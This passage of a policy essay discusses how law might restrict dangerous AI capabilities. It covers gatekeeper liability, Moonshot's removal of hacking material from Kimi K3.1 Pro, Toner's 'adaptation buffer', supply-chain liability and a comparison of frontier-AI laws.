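Legal scholars asked similar questions long before modern AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should hold gatekeepers liable for other people's misconduct. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang summarises Kraakman's conditions as efficacy, cost and incentive. A good gatekeeper can stop the misconduct before the police could, at lower cost, and already has some reason to try. An auditor, for example, sees a company's accounts before investors do and has a reputation to protect.

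For an AI developer, this reasoning leads to three tests. The threat of punishment must be too weak to deter wrongdoers, the developer must be able to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, and wrongdoers must be unable to get the same help elsewhere.

Deterrence is usually weak for online fraud and hacking, so they meet that condition for restricting capabilities. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, expects weak deterrence to spread as AI agents become more autonomous, because it will be harder to hold a person responsible for what an agent does. That is a reasonable worry about agents with vague instructions or many users. In the Medicare and AISI incidents, however, it was clear who had run the agents once the operators reported what had happened, and the difficulty was proving legal fault.

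Preventing some harms blocks more legitimate use than preventing others. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer can refuse most requests for it without blocking much legitimate work. A fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to stop the fraud would also block a lot of marketing. Hacking falls in between. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) adds that no known safeguard prevents all misuse, although developers of closed models have more technical options than those who publish their models' weights.

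A developer may also have weaker incentives to prevent wrongdoing than an auditor. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) notes that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to police, and may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. He argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is difficult to prove.

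Weak attribution can also make gatekeeper liability less effective. Huang points out that when the authorities detect fewer wrongdoers, they also discover fewer gatekeepers who failed to stop them, so gatekeepers have less reason to try to stop wrongdoing. A court can't blame a developer for helping a hacker unless someone establishes which model the hacker used. A regulator can avoid this problem by checking a developer's safeguards before any harm occurs.

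*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding participating developers from tort claims over what users do with their models. Developers would remain liable for their own use of a model, so the shield would not have covered OpenAI in the Medicare case. The proposal would remove lawsuits that often fail for lack of evidence, but also the threat of the few that might succeed. Its value would depend on how strict the private oversight replacing those lawsuits was.

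### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Open-weight models make it much easier for wrongdoers to go elsewhere, as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi suggested. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers who publish weights also publish rules for using them, but face practical and legal barriers to enforcing those rules.

A developer can still reduce a model's abilities before publishing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) says the company considers the model its most capable open-weight model of its size. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor,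 Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the removal cancelled only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. One explanation is that general programming ability makes a model better at hacking even without training in it. If so, removing more of the hacking ability might have made the model worse at ordinary programming.

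Anyone with enough computing power and expertise could also restore the ability by training the published weights further on the material Moonshot left out. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model appears to use the same base as K3 and to differ mainly in its later training. Most criminals could not do this retraining, but a government probably could. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but Moonshot cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

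Size still limits who can run such a model privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor them and block misuse as the developer of a closed model would. But a wrongdoer needs to find only one hosting company that doesn't check.

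A restriction on closed models remains useful for about as long as open-weight models trail them. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in December 2026. The gap in a particular skill, such as hacking, may differ greatly from the average. Still, a developer that withholds a new ability can usually expect to keep it from wrongdoers only for months.

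### Restriction as a way to buy time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks a delay can be worthwhile. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the most advanced models from any fixed level of ability. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching last year's best model falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

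A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. To keep that level of ability out of everyone's hands, a government would have to monitor more and more people as the amount of equipment needed fell. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs a little less uranium each year, until the authorities have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

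Toner proposes treating the delay between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it is widely available as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies should strengthen their defences, for example by repairing software, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, but not attempts to hold the ability back indefinitely.

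This answers part of the open-weight objection, because a restriction that eventually fails may still have given defenders time. But defenders can be slow to use that time. In April 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices create known pathogens. The White House issued its stricter DNA-screening policy 19 months later, and the policy will not take full effect until October 2027. A three-month delay would make little difference to a response that takes two and a half years.

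Software companies can move faster, sometimes issuing a fix within days, so even a short delay could help against hacking. A delay would help much less where hospitals or utilities take months to install the fix. Toner herself doubts that adaptation will be enough if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once.

She applies her argument to misuse by people, not to the danger that humans could lose control of highly capable AI systems. She is more open to controls on the most advanced models to address that danger. Those controls are also more practical, since very few organisations can build the largest computing clusters.

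### Blunt rules and imperfect tests

Curl and Rozenshtein accept that upstream controls are useful when wrongdoers are out of reach, because a few chip and cloud companies supply almost everyone. But a chip company knows little about how its customers use the chips, so its controls tend to be blunt. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible.

Verified access narrows a restriction by restoring the capability to people with a good reason to use it. Without it, a developer may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Verification does not help people who have a legitimate reason but no suitable documents or employer, such as hobbyists who look for software flaws.

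A restriction based on dangerous abilities also needs a way to measure them, and the Kimi scores show how awkward it is to set a threshold. A ban on models scoring above 85% would have stopped the unfiltered version but allowed the published one, even though the published one was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. It would also have encouraged developers to aim for scores just below 85%.

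Outsiders can now test the published weights, but they can't check the 90.5% figure unless Moonshot shares the version it withheld. A test score is also weak evidence of how much damage people will do with a model. Trials with human participants provide more direct evidence, but the models in Hong and colleagues' biology trial were out of date by publication.

Training compute is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger, as o1-mini showed. A compute threshold is probably best used to decide which models to examine more closely. That way, a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold pays for a test but keeps the product.

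### Power in a few hands

Restrictions give more power to whoever decides what is dangerous. Some of that power goes to governments, as in the June order to Anthropic, and some to companies. Van Loo warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that enlisting firms as enforcers can create a large area of unaccountable authority if the system is badly designed. If a developer wrongly suspects a researcher of planning an attack, the researcher may have no court or ombudsman to turn to.

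Banking provides evidence for this concern. Huang describes banks that faced penalties for money laundering and left Caribbean countries altogether, because that was safer than judging each customer. Poorer people with unusual finances are among those most likely to lose their accounts. A developer facing heavy penalties could similarly refuse to serve whole countries or professions.

Competition can make this worse. If two banks are equally careful, each gains by becoming slightly stricter, because wrongdoers then move to the other. The other bank responds, and both may end up stricter than is good for society. Open-weight models could weaken this effect among AI developers by giving rejected customers another option, but criminals can use them too.

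Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that a few large developers could gain enough political influence to weaken the rules meant to constrain them. But a regulator can watch five companies more closely than fifty. A right of appeal and published criteria for refusing customers would reduce the danger, although overly detailed criteria would show offenders how to avoid them.

### Duties on only one part of the supply chain

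A rule that applies to one company can make another less careful. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular market. The developer acts first. Both can pay to make the product safer, which increases the revenue they share.

Suppose that two companies contribute to a product's safety. Each earns 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays x² to add x units. These numbers are invented, and the division of revenue is fixed, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each company makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

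Now suppose a regulator requires a safety level of at least 1.8 but makes only the second company responsible for it. The developer can contribute nothing to safety and leave the second company to meet the requirement alone. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, while the second company's falls to 0.36. The product's safety is 1.8, lower than it was without regulation.

If the regulator instead requires the developer to add at least 1.2 units and the finished product to reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 units and earns 3.36. The product is safer and both companies earn more, because each can rely on the other to contribute.

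The damage comes from weak rules, which require no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. The model assumes that both companies obey the law and that customers pay for safety, so it applies better to a medical chatbot than to a tool for scammers. Laufer and colleagues did not test it on an actual law.

The result is a stronger objection to regulating only downstream companies than to regulating developers. But regulating only developers may let downstream companies profit from risky uses. In a numerical example with one developer and three downstream companies, a rule on the developer alone made all three products slightly safer. Adding a rule for the downstream companies kept that gain and made the least safe product even safer.

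### What the law requires of frontier developers

Existing laws on advanced models mostly require developers to test them, manage the risks and disclose what they have done. A power to block a model is less common, though both federal bills below would create one.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Main requirements | Can the government block a model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
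| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce risks, secure them, report incidents | Yes, it can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety plans and model reports, report incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
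| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on terms close to SB 53's | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Yes | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Federal approval before release | Yes | Not law |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are capability-based in that a model's training triggers them, but neither limits what a model can do. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a plan, following it and reporting what went wrong. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped that ban when it amended the law to resemble California's.

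The EU's rules go further than disclosure. The European Commission can evaluate models itself and have them restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but suppliers do not need its approval before releasing them.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that both federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and that neither would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be the most restrictive rule in the table because the developer would have to wait for permission. Its success would depend heavily on the quality of the tests. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding safety standards in advance, which would leave more to the regulator's judgment.

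These laws seem to be motivated mainly by the scale of the possible harm, rather than by the difficulty of tracing offenders. SB 53's findings refer to catastrophic risks from malicious use and from malfunctions, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The EU Act's recitals list major accidents, weapons and offensive cyber abilities. The federal bills' blocking powers depend on how dangerous a model is. As Shavell's model showed, harms this large can justify rules in advance even if everyone knows who caused them.

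A power to block models is much more useful before release than after it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that once a company has built a model with a dangerous ability, a court can order the company to destroy it or forbid its use. But outsiders cannot easily confirm that the company has deleted every copy, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise, so the court largely has to rely on the company's sworn statement.
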